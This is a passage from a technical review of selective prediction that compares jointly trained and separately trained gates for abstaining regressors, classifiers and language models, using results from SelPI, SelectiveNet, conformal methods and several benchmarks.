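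if each gate meets its budget. Two budgets of 0.85 therefore guarantee a coverage of 0.70. With yes-or-no gates, each rejects at most 15% of inputs, so together they reject at most 30%. If each rejects exactly 15%, coverage is 70% when they reject entirely different inputs and 85% when they reject the same ones.

SelPI adds a penalty based on this minimum:

ν · max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1 − average of g₁·g₂)²

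Rubi and Katz include the penalty to stop the gates from rejecting different inputs, which they say would leave coverage well below either budget. But when both gates meet their budgets, the bound already guarantees the required coverage, so the penalty is zero even if the gates reject entirely different inputs.

The penalty matters only when at least one gate falls below its budget. Suppose both budgets are 0.85 but each gate accepts only 80% of inputs. If the gates reject different inputs, coverage is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.01ν. If they reject the same inputs, coverage is 0.80 and the penalty is zero. Requiring coverage of 0.80 in the formula, rather than 0.70, would push the gates to agree even when both meet their budgets.

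After training, SelPI sets each gate's cutoff on validation data to match that gate's budget. This guarantees 70% coverage on those data whether or not training included the penalty. Rubi and Katz report no experiment without the penalty.

The penalty also adds a second product to the objective, the product of the two gates. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and the budgets are 0.75, so the required coverage is 0.5. If both gates accept only A, or both accept only B, the average product is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. Midway between these two settings, every gate value is 0.5, so the average product is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.0625ν. A convex function that is zero at two points can't be positive between them, so this penalty is not convex.

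### Learned gates against width

Rubi and Katz used 18 tabular data sets, with between 308 and 581,835 examples each, and two image tasks. The image tasks were estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands and estimating people's ages from about 172,000 face photographs (IMDB-WIKI).

They compared the gate with interval width by ranking one trained model's test inputs separately by the gate, by width and by an oracle that uses the actual losses. They scored each accepted interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed. An interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if it captures the true value and 90 if the true value is 22. A method can't do well on this score by giving narrow intervals that often miss or wide ones that never miss (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*).

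In a single-gate version of SelPI, the learned gate had a better interval score than gating by width on all 20 data sets, and closed a median of 87% of the gap to the oracle. It also had a lower point error on all 20, but closed only 59% of the gap in point error.

Rubi and Katz compared the two-gate version with a width threshold at about 70% coverage, and the two-gate version had the better interval score on all 18 tabular data sets. The intervals it accepted were typically 9% wider than those the width threshold accepted, but 5.4% of them missed the true value, compared with 11.3% for the width threshold.

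Jointly trained classifiers often do better with softmax response than with their own gate, as Mishra and colleagues also note. But interval width is a much worse substitute for the gate because it ranks misses backwards.

These comparisons isolate the gate, but they don't show whether joint training produces a better system. For that, SelPI has to beat an interval model trained separately and thresholded by its own width. The last column of the table makes this comparison for six of the tabular data sets, at 50% coverage:

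| Data set | Gap to oracle closed, interval score | Gap to oracle closed, point error | SelPI's point error against the separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video transcoding | 99.8% | 98.7% | 53% lower |
| Diamonds | 99.7% | 94.9% | 2% higher |
| Naval | 97.2% | 89.1% | 255% higher |
| Concrete | 84.1% | 57.2% | 16% lower |
| Power plant | 52.6% | 16.0% | 3% lower |
| Particulate matter | 33.7% | 14.7% | 6% lower |

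On Naval, where the task is predicting wear in a ship's gas turbine, the gate looks nearly perfect, but the system has more than three times the error of the separate model. Joint training made the predictor much worse, with twice the error of the ordinary interval model at full coverage, so the gate had many bad predictions to reject that the separate model would not have made.

Over the whole range of coverage, SelPI had a lower point error than the separate model on 16 data sets and a higher one on three. The median improvement on the tabular data was about 6% at 50% coverage and 4% at 70%.

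The weakest result was on IMDB-WIKI, where the gate's interval score was 51.95, compared with 52.99 for width and 38.20 for the oracle. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet, which gives no intervals, was off by 6.29 years on average, compared with 7.80 for SelPI with one gate. With two gates, SelPI's typical error at 70% to 80% coverage was 8.16 years, worse than the 7.68 years of an ordinary interval model that answered every photograph.

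SelectiveNet's error on IMDB-WIKI fell from 7.26 years to 6.29 when it rejected 30% of the photographs, so its gate found some worth rejecting. This counts against Rubi and Katz's suggestion that little of the error comes from a minority of photographs that a gate could reject. SelPI's joint objective may instead have trained a worse predictor and gate.

On the tabular data, the two-gate version had a lower point error than SelectiveNet on 14 of 18 data sets at 70% coverage. Part of this advantage comes from the underlying networks. On the smallest data set, for instance, SelectiveNet's error at full coverage was already four times that of the ordinary interval model.

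The two-gate version also had a lower point error than the single-gate version on all 18 tabular data sets. But Rubi and Katz tuned the two-gate version by searching at least 149 configurations per data set for the lowest point error, and they did no such search for the single-gate version. The gates specialise only partly. In the earlier table, the value gate predicts misses better than it predicts large errors inside the interval, and interval width predicts those large errors better than either gate.

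### What the frozen network isolates

The most direct test of joint training compares it with training in two stages. Rubi and Katz trained an ordinary interval model, froze its network, and then trained a gate on the frozen network's features. At 50% coverage, the two-stage method had a higher point error than joint training on 15 of 18 data sets, with a median increase of 5.6%. If neither method were better, joint training would do better on 15 or more data sets only about once in 265 tries.

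The result on any one data set is less reliable. The changes ranged from 20% lower error on Naval to 54% higher error on video transcoding. Rubi and Katz also tried a minor change to the capture penalty, replacing the number of accepted inputs with the batch size. This raised the error on nine data sets and lowered it on the other nine, but the error on video transcoding rose by 39%. Much of the 54% increase could therefore be due to chance differences between training runs.

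The median increase of 5.6% is also larger than the 2.0% increase from removing the auxiliary heads. Unlike a frozen network, a network without those heads still learns from the gate.

The frozen-network test keeps a learned gate in both systems, so the 5.6% can't come from replacing interval width with a better signal. Joint training could still produce it by letting the predictor specialise in the inputs it will answer, by letting the network develop features that help the gate, or both. Rubi and Katz emphasise the features and conclude that the gates help shape them as well as use them.

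There is also evidence that the predictor specialised. At full coverage, SelPI's point error was a median of 4.4% higher than the ordinary interval model's. When Rubi and Katz kept the extra heads but set the coverage target to 100%, the increase was only 0.6%. Most of the increase therefore came from training the predictor for a subset of inputs. Training a separate gate network alongside a frozen predictor would help to separate the two explanations. If that gate recovered the 5.6%, the predictor would not have needed to specialise.

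The test measures point error, and interval width is a good gate for that. If the frozen-network results and the comparison with a separate model used the same SelPI models, a gate on a frozen network beat a width threshold on only about half the data sets. The learned gate's larger advantage was in the interval score, and Rubi and Katz don't report how freezing the network affected that score.

### Why uneven noise helps the gate

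The gate's advantage over width was larger on data sets with uneven noise, where some inputs are much harder to predict than others. Rubi and Katz measured unevenness by how closely the ranking of the ordinary model's interval widths matched the ranking of its point errors. Across the 20 data sets, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the share of the gap to the oracle that the gate closed.

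The gate gains most where interval width is a good guide to error. Even there, widths can rank the errors correctly but still be the wrong size. When Lawal and colleagues tested sets of five networks on inputs outside the training conditions, the rank correlation between width and error was typically 0.65, yet the intervals captured only 60% of true values.

If the noise level is the same for every input, one interval width suits them all, and most misses are random, so no gate can predict them. The oracle still avoids them because it uses the outcomes, so a large gap can remain between it and a learned gate. If the noise level varies, the network has to learn a different width for each kind of input. Where it makes the intervals too narrow, as for the quiet inputs in the earlier example, misses become common enough for a gate to learn where they occur.

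Rubi and Katz also say that the advantage vanishes on nearly deterministic problems, which have little noise of any kind, but their results don't support this. The gate closed 97% of the gap on Naval, which they describe as nearly deterministic.

### No guarantee for accepted inputs

SelPI trains for a 95% capture rate but doesn't guarantee it on new inputs. Split conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee for intervals from any model. It measures how far true values in a separate calibration set fall outside their intervals, then widens every interval enough to capture slightly more than 95% of those values. New intervals then capture at least 95% of true values on average if the calibration and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

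This guarantee applies to all inputs together, so the capture rate can be lower on the subset a gate accepts. In the example with quiet and noisy inputs, the intervals already capture 95% overall, so calibration would barely change them. If the gate kept only the quiet inputs, the capture rate would still be 92%.

The remedy is to calibrate on accepted inputs only. But if the gate's cutoff depends on the calibration inputs and not on the new one, the accepted inputs are no longer exchangeable. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) restores exchangeability by computing the cutoff from the calibration inputs and the new input together. The system must then recompute the cutoff for every new input.

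Xu and colleagues developed this method for classifiers that output sets of possible labels. Their proof of exchangeability covers any selection rule that treats all inputs alike, so it should extend to SelPI's two cutoffs if the calibration data wasn't used in training. A 95% guarantee would need at least 19 accepted calibration inputs.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier methods don't certify the risk on accepted inputs when the user picks the best pair of cutoffs from a grid. SelPI would therefore need fresh calibration data after searching over many pairs of budgets.

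Even a guarantee for accepted inputs would hold only on average across them, so the capture rates of narrow and wide accepted intervals could still differ. They differed by at most 1.7 percentage points on the six largest tabular data sets, but by up to 37.5 points on the smallest.

The guarantee would also fail if new inputs no longer resembled the calibration data. Lawal and colleagues found that intervals from conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of true values on all seven engineering data sets when training and test inputs came from the same conditions. When test inputs came from outside those conditions, the average share fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, including three conformal ones.

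## When a separately trained predictor is good enough

A simple alternative to joint training is to train the predictor on all inputs as usual, freeze it, and then fit a gate to its errors, which avoids searching over gate and predictor together. In Rubi and Katz's frozen-network test, the median increase in error over joint training was 5.6% at half coverage. In theory, this alternative does as well as joint training if the predictor is flexible enough.

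### Why the gate drops out

Let R(a, x) be the average loss of answer a on input x, taken over the labels that x can have. In the cost form, the expected total is

E[g(x) · R(f(x), x) + c · (1 − g(x))]

The predictor appears only in R(f(x), x), and the gate value that multiplies it is never negative. Let f*(x) be the answer with the lowest average loss on x. Replacing f with f* can't raise the total for any gate, because the loss falls or stays the same where the gate accepts, and the answer doesn't matter where it rejects. We can therefore find f* before choosing a gate.

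The same holds under a coverage budget, because selective risk is E[g · R] / E[g], and both the denominator and the budget depend only on g.

This proof chooses the answer for each input separately, so it needs a predictor that can be any function. For squared loss, a much weaker condition is enough. Let m(x) be the average label at x and v(x) the variance of the labels there. For any gate,

E[g · (f − y)²] = E[g · (f − m)²] + E[g · v]

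The cross term disappears because the average label at x is m(x). The predictor affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when f = m, so the available functions only have to include m. Li and colleagues call this condition weak realizability because it allows noisy labels. Straight-line predictors meet it whenever the average label is linear in x, however complicated the noise and the gate are.

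If the available functions don't include m, ordinary training can pick the wrong predictor. Li and colleagues redraw a 2021 example by Bansal and colleagues, with 35 points and a person who is always right. The most accurate linear classifier gets 24 points right, but the person has to take 20 points to leave only one error. Another linear classifier gets only 21 right, but the person can reach the same result by taking 15. A classifier with a curved boundary removes the conflict because it can do well in one region without doing badly in another.

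### How much an imperfect predictor costs

Li and colleagues also bound the loss when m is not available. Let b(x) = f(x) − m(x) be the predictor's bias. With a perfect gate, the cost on input x is min(v + b², c), while the lowest possible cost is min(v, c). The difference is at most b². A real gate has to estimate the predictor's expected error R(x) = v + b² by some R̂(x). It makes the wrong choice only if c lies between the two, so a wrong choice costs at most |R̂ − R|. Averaging over inputs gives

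excess cost ≤ E[(f − m)²] + E[|R̂ − R|]

The bound therefore reduces the whole problem to two ordinary regressions, one for the labels and one for the errors. But it is informative only if its right side is below c, since rejecting every input gives a loss at most c above the best possible. In the six-input problem with c = 0.1, the full-data fit θ = 0.5 has an average squared bias of 0.29, so the bound gives no information. Even with the best gate for it, this fit has a loss of 0.097 per input, nearly twice the 0.05 of the best predictor and gate pair.

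### Learning only the gate

Sometimes it is impractical to train the predictor jointly with the gate. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* considers decontextualization, the task of rewriting a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone. A sentence can have many good rewrites, but the training data contain only one or a few of them. During joint training, people would therefore have to judge every new output the predictor produces. With a fixed predictor, they can label its outputs once as right (a = +1) or wrong (a = −1).

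The gate outputs a score r(x) and accepts when it is positive. The loss is

1[a = −1] · 1[r > 0] + c · 1[r ≤ 0]

The first factor is now a known 0 or 1. Accepting a wrong output incurs 1 − c more loss than rejecting it, and rejecting a right output incurs c more loss than accepting it. Learning the gate is therefore ordinary two-class classification with different penalties for the two mistakes. This is still hard because, even for linear gates, it includes the NP-hard problem of finding an accurate halfspace when the labels are noisy.

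The paper uses the same steps as Max Hinge and Plus Hinge, with exponentials, to obtain a convex bound:

exp((α/2)(r − a)) + c · exp(−βr)

The constants have to satisfy

2βc/α = c · exp(α/2) + (1 − c) · exp(−α/2)

This condition makes the ideal score zero when the output has a probability of 1 − c of being right, which is the cutoff in Chow's rule. With α = 4 and c = 0.07, β is about 18.4. If the gate can be any function, a surrogate loss within ε of its minimum puts the true loss within about 0.71√ε of its own minimum. For example, ε = 0.0002 guarantees a true loss within 0.01 of its minimum.

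The researchers labelled 2,000 rewrites produced by MT5 XXL, a large language model, and 89% were acceptable. They trained another large model as the gate on 1,500 of the rewrites, tested it on the other 500, and repeated this for four splits. At c = 0.07, the gate accepted 90.6% of rewrites, and 5.1% of those were wrong. A perfect gate could have accepted about 93.6% at a 5% error rate. The same gate model trained with cross-entropy accepted only 64.4% at about the same error rate.

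By these figures, in a test set of 500, the better gate rejected about 32 of the 55 wrong rewrites and only 15 good ones. The cross-entropy gate rejected about 39 wrong ones, but also nearly 140 good ones. Part of this difference may be due to an unlucky cutoff, because the researchers set the cross-entropy gate's cutoff on half the test examples, which included fewer than 30 wrong rewrites. The experiment has no jointly trained system for comparison, but it shows that training the gate well can help a lot even when the predictor is fixed.

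### Tests on small regression problems

Li and colleagues compared SelectiveNet with two-stage training on eight public data sets, averaging ten runs. One two-stage system trained a network on all inputs, froze all but its output layers, and fitted SelectiveNet's prediction and selection heads on top. The other kept the ordinary predictor and fitted a linear function to predict its squared error. They also ran SelectiveNet without its auxiliary loss, so that it learned only from the inputs it accepted. The table gives the mean squared error when each system could reject 30% of inputs:

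| Data set | SelectiveNet | SelectiveNet without auxiliary loss | Frozen body, SelectiveNet heads | Ordinary predictor, error prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 45.16 | 66.04 | 35.92 | 33.35 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Airfoil | 4.85 | 4.98 | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| Energy | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Housing | 6.01 | 6.25 | 6.03 | 6.75 |
| Solar | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
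| Forest | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.30 | 2.22 |
| Parkinsons | 12.13 | 11.72 | 13.56 | 6.94 |

Across these and two smaller rejection budgets, the fully separate system had a lower error than SelectiveNet in 12 comparisons, a higher error in 11, and the same error in one. On Wine and Forest, the separate system rejected more than its budget allowed, which helped it in those comparisons. Li and colleagues conclude that SelectiveNet's earlier success came from its architecture, in which the gate reads high-level features, and not from joint training.

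The evidence for this is weak because the networks were not well trained. At the same coverage, SelectiveNet's error on the concrete data was 27.94 in the original experiments and 18.59 when Salem and colleagues retrained it, both well below every figure in the first row of the table. The data splits differ, but comparing poorly trained systems gives little evidence of which method is better when both work properly.

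With a fixed cost per rejection, one two-stage system had the lowest loss in all 32 comparisons. Its gate estimates the predictor's error at a new input from the errors ℓᵢ on validation inputs xᵢ:

R̂(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ) · ℓᵢ / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

The weight k is large for validation inputs close to x and small for distant ones, and the gate accepts when R̂(x) is at most c. The order of training can't explain this success by itself, because at c = 2, SelectiveNet's heads on a frozen body did worse than SelectiveNet on five data sets and better on two. The advantage more likely comes from the flexible gate and from fitting it to data the predictor had not seen, where its errors better reflect those it will make on new inputs.

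### Replacing the gate of a trained network

Feng and colleagues took networks trained with SelectiveNet's loss or with an extra abstain class and replaced the gate. They ignored the selection head or abstain output and used softmax response on the ordinary classes to decide when to abstain. This gave better results at every coverage on all the data sets they tested, without extra computation. Adding a term to the training loss that penalises spread-out class probabilities improved the results further.

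If a jointly trained network does better without its own gate, its advantage over ordinary training must come from the classifier. The classifier may have specialised in the inputs the gate was likely to accept, as the theory of joint training predicts, or the unusual loss may have made it better in general, as a regulariser does. Specialisation should raise accuracy at the coverage budget and lower it on the rejected inputs. But the extra-class methods made fewer errors than ordinary training at full coverage in their original CIFAR-10 comparisons, which favours the second explanation.

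This finding does not carry over to regression, where interval width was a poor substitute for SelPI's learned gate.

### A benchmark of 18 methods

Most published comparisons cover a few image collections. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tables. All methods used the same type of network on a given data set, and each had 20 trials to tune its settings. The researchers used a separate calibration set to choose the cutoff for each of seven coverages between 70% and 99%.

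To combine data sets of different difficulty, they divided each method's error on the answered inputs by the error of always guessing the most common class. The table gives this relative error for the two best and two worst methods on each type of task:

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
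| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network with softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |

The ensemble, which averages the softmax outputs of several ordinary networks, ranked first at every coverage. A single ordinary network with a threshold came close behind. No jointly trained method did better on average, including the versions of SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training that use softmax response instead of their own gates.

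Separate training does not always work well, however. REG and SELE also train the predictor first and a gate afterwards, but they set aside half the training data for the gate, and they are among the worst methods. Deep Gamblers is the only joint method in the table, so the benchmark supports using a simple threshold on a network trained with all the data, but it does not support two-stage training in general.

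The differences among the top methods are also small. Depending on the coverage and the task, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Pugnana and colleagues measured uncertainty by resampling the test inputs 100 times, which leaves out the variation between training runs. Even some of the significant differences might therefore not hold if the models were retrained.

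The benchmark also checked which classes the methods reject. On seven data sets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of inputs, nearly all methods rejected that class more often. SelectiveNet was the worst at 70% coverage, where the rarer class's share of answered inputs fell to 0.375 times its share of all inputs. If 20 of 100 patients have a disease, such a gate would answer about 5 of those 20 and 65 of the 80 healthy ones. This ratio of shares was below one half for 11 of the 18 methods. Only two methods designed for this problem kept the classes in proportion, and both apply their gate to an ordinary trained classifier.

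Rare classes tend to have higher losses early in training. SelectiveNet's gate responds by giving those inputs less weight in the predictor's training, which could explain why SelectiveNet came last. A threshold added after training also favours the common class, but it can't make the predictor worse at the rare one.

### A result in favour of joint training

Li and Passonneau (2024), in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, report the opposite result on four collections of students' written answers to science, physics and statistics questions. (This is a different Li from the regression work.) A classifier grades each answer, and a gate decides whether to send it to a teacher. The gate has its own language model and also reads the classifier's features. Training has three phases:

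1. The classifier trains alone for ten passes through the data.
2. The classifier stays fixed while the gate learns to predict its mistakes, also for ten passes.
3. Both train together on the classifier's cross-entropy, the gate's cross-entropy and a reward for good decisions. The reward is high when the gate accepts a right grade or rejects a wrong one, and low otherwise.

The baseline trains the classifier and the gate separately with cross-entropy. Joint training had higher accuracy in all eight comparisons, which used two types of classifier on each collection. But this accuracy counts every answer sent to a teacher as correct, and the systems sent different shares of their answers. One threshold baseline scored 100% because it sent every answer to a teacher.

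Subtracting the deferred answers gives the accuracy on the answers that the classifier actually graded. In five of the eight comparisons, the two systems deferred within one percentage point of each other:

| Data set and classifier | Deferred, separate | Deferred, joint | Accuracy on the rest, separate | Accuracy on the rest, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE, specialised network | 7.8% | 8.2% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
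| BEETLE, BERT | 10.7% | 10.7% | 80.9% | 83.5% |
| Mid-PHYS, BERT | 5.5% | 5.4% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| ISTUDIO, specialised network | 2.5% | 1.8% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| ISTUDIO, BERT | 0.2% | 0.8% | 82.8% | 83.2% |

Joint training still leads in every row, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so the way of counting doesn't explain the result. The largest gain, on Mid-PHYS, is the least convincing because the separate gate did slightly worse there than deferring answers at random. BERT, a general-purpose language model, grades 78.8% of all Mid-PHYS answers correctly, and random deferral would keep accuracy at about that level. A plain softmax threshold reached 81.3% while deferring 5.9% of answers, almost the same as joint training.

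These gains do not come from multiplying the loss by the gate. The classifier's cross-entropy gives every training answer the same weight, so training does not favor the answers the classifier will keep over those it will defer. The gate influences the classifier only through the features they share, as in the experiments of Montreuil and colleagues. Li and Passonneau report that the classifier itself became more accurate, as often happens when a model is trained on two related tasks. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training in the third phase.

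### What separates a selective model from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot study the gap in accuracy between a real model and a perfect selector, which rejects every error before any correct answer. The gap is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the ranking error, the accuracy lost because the gate doesn't rank inputs by their true chance of a correct answer. The second would remain even if the gate ranked inputs this way, because chance decides some of the errors.

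Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time on half the inputs and 60% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so at 50% coverage a perfect selector would accept only correct predictions and reach 100%. Ranking inputs by their true chance of a correct prediction gives 90%. A gate that takes 70% of its accepted inputs from the easier half gets 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. A better ranking could remove nine points of the 19-point gap between this gate and the perfect selector.

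Rabanser and Papernot go further and bound the gap by the sum of five terms. The last column of the table is an assessment of each term from the results above:

| Term | Meaning | Can joint training reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Errors on accepted inputs that no predictor could avoid | Only by accepting less noisy inputs, which a separate gate can also do |
| Predictor limits | Additional errors on accepted inputs because the predictor is too simple | Yes, if the predictor specialises |
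| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | Sometimes, through shared features |
| Sampling error | Chance variation in a finite test set | No |
| Optimisation and shift | Incomplete training, and new inputs unlike the training data | No, and it can make optimisation harder |

The five terms don't divide the gap into shares, because label noise and predictor limits together already account for every error on accepted inputs. The bound therefore holds without the ranking term. The printed formula for predictor limits is also flawed, because it uses the distance between the probability that the model's answer is right and the probability that the label is 1. If the label is 1 with probability 0.1 and the model answers 0, this distance is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8, although no model could do better on that input. The formula was presumably meant to give the highest achievable probability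 of being right minus the model's own probability.

The experiments are more useful than the bound. On CIFAR-100, larger networks were closer to the ideal, which indicates that the predictor's limits matter. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap to the ideal slightly, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks reduced it most.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict an image classifier's mistakes from its internal features, using images held out from the classifier's training. On CIFAR-10, it could add little to softmax response. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, it predicted mistakes considerably better than softmax response. The features of an ordinary classifier therefore contained information about its errors that softmax response did not capture. A gate trained afterwards can use that information without changing the classifier.

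Other methods improve the ranking without any new training. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) compares confidence scores computed from the outputs of a trained classifier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a score based on copies of the network saved during ordinary training. The score marks an input as doubtful if earlier copies gave a different answer from the final network.

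### Language models

Rabanser and Papernot repeated part of their analysis on Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The gate used the probability of the first word fragment of the answer. The last two columns average the gap over all coverages:

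| Model size | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, MMLU | Average gap, ARC-Challenge | Average gap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 59.6% | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 74.5% | 0.091 | 0.082 |

Tripling the model's size reduced the gap by 20% to 23% with no change to the gate. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to label noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and a language model agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter would also include questions that are merely hard for language models.

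Rescaling the model's probabilities improved their calibration but not the gap, while averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both. None of these systems had a trained gate, so these gains didn't require joint training, but the results don't show what joint training would add.

The two 2026 studies mentioned earlier come closer to a direct comparison, but they reach different conclusions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* attributes most of the benefit of abstention training to better answers. Liu, Regol and colleagues found an advantage for joint training in routing, though the joint training did not include the language models themselves.

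### Small predictors, restricted inputs and uneven noise

The separation argument fails most clearly for small predictors. The linear classifiers in the 35-point example can't fit every region well, so training has to favor one over another. The same is true of the tiny models that Gangrade and colleagues put in front of a cloud network. With a linear model on the device, their bracketing method sent clearly fewer handwritten digits to the cloud than a confidence threshold did. A larger predictor would also remove the conflict, but a phone or sensor may not have room for one.

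It can also fail for a large predictor if the gate has information that the predictor lacks. Suppose that the predictor sees only part of the input, u, while the gate sees all of it. Under squared loss, the best answer is then

f(u) = E[g · y | u] / E[g | u]

which depends on the gate. For example, one sensor reading may cover two equally common groups, with average labels of 0 and 1. Ordinary training answers 0.5 for both. If the gate can tell the groups apart and rejects the second, the right answer becomes 0, and the ordinary predictor has a squared bias of 0.25 on everything it answers. The reverse case is harmless. A gate that sees less than the predictor is still a function of x, so the proof applies.

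Uneven noise is a subtler case because it doesn't change the best predictor, only how well a finite sample can reveal it. Take a linear relation through the origin, and suppose that half of the n training inputs have noise with variance 1 and the other half have noise with variance s. Both halves have the same spread of x. The variance of the fitted slope is then proportional to

(1 + s) / (2n) when training on all inputs, and 2/n when training on the quiet half only

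Dropping the noisy half reduces the variance from 5/n to 2/n when s = 9, makes no difference when s = 3, and doubles the variance from 1/n to 2/n when s = 1. A gate that rejects noisy inputs during training can therefore improve even a predictor that meets Li and colleagues' condition, but only if the noise is uneven enough to make up for the lost data. Weighting each input by the inverse of its noise variance reduces the variance further, to 1.8/n when s = 9, and needs no gate.

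These cases explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The evidence for thresholds comes mostly from deep classifiers that answer at least 70% of inputs, where joint training often has little left to improve. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, for example, ordinary training with softmax response had an error of 0.68% at 80% coverage, so no other method could have lowered the error by more than 0.68 percentage points. The evidence for joint training comes mostly from small devices, from systems whose predictor and gate share features, and from regression, where no equally good confidence score is available.

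One way to check whether a predictor would benefit from joint training is to retrain it on only the inputs its gate accepts. If its error on new accepted inputs falls, fitting the rejected inputs was making it less accurate on the accepted ones. If the error doesn't fall, a much better pair of predictor and gate may still exist. In the six-input problem, retraining barely lowers the selective risk, although another pair has no error. Training a much larger predictor is a more reliable check. If that doesn't lower the error on accepted inputs either, the original predictor was probably flexible enough for separate training.
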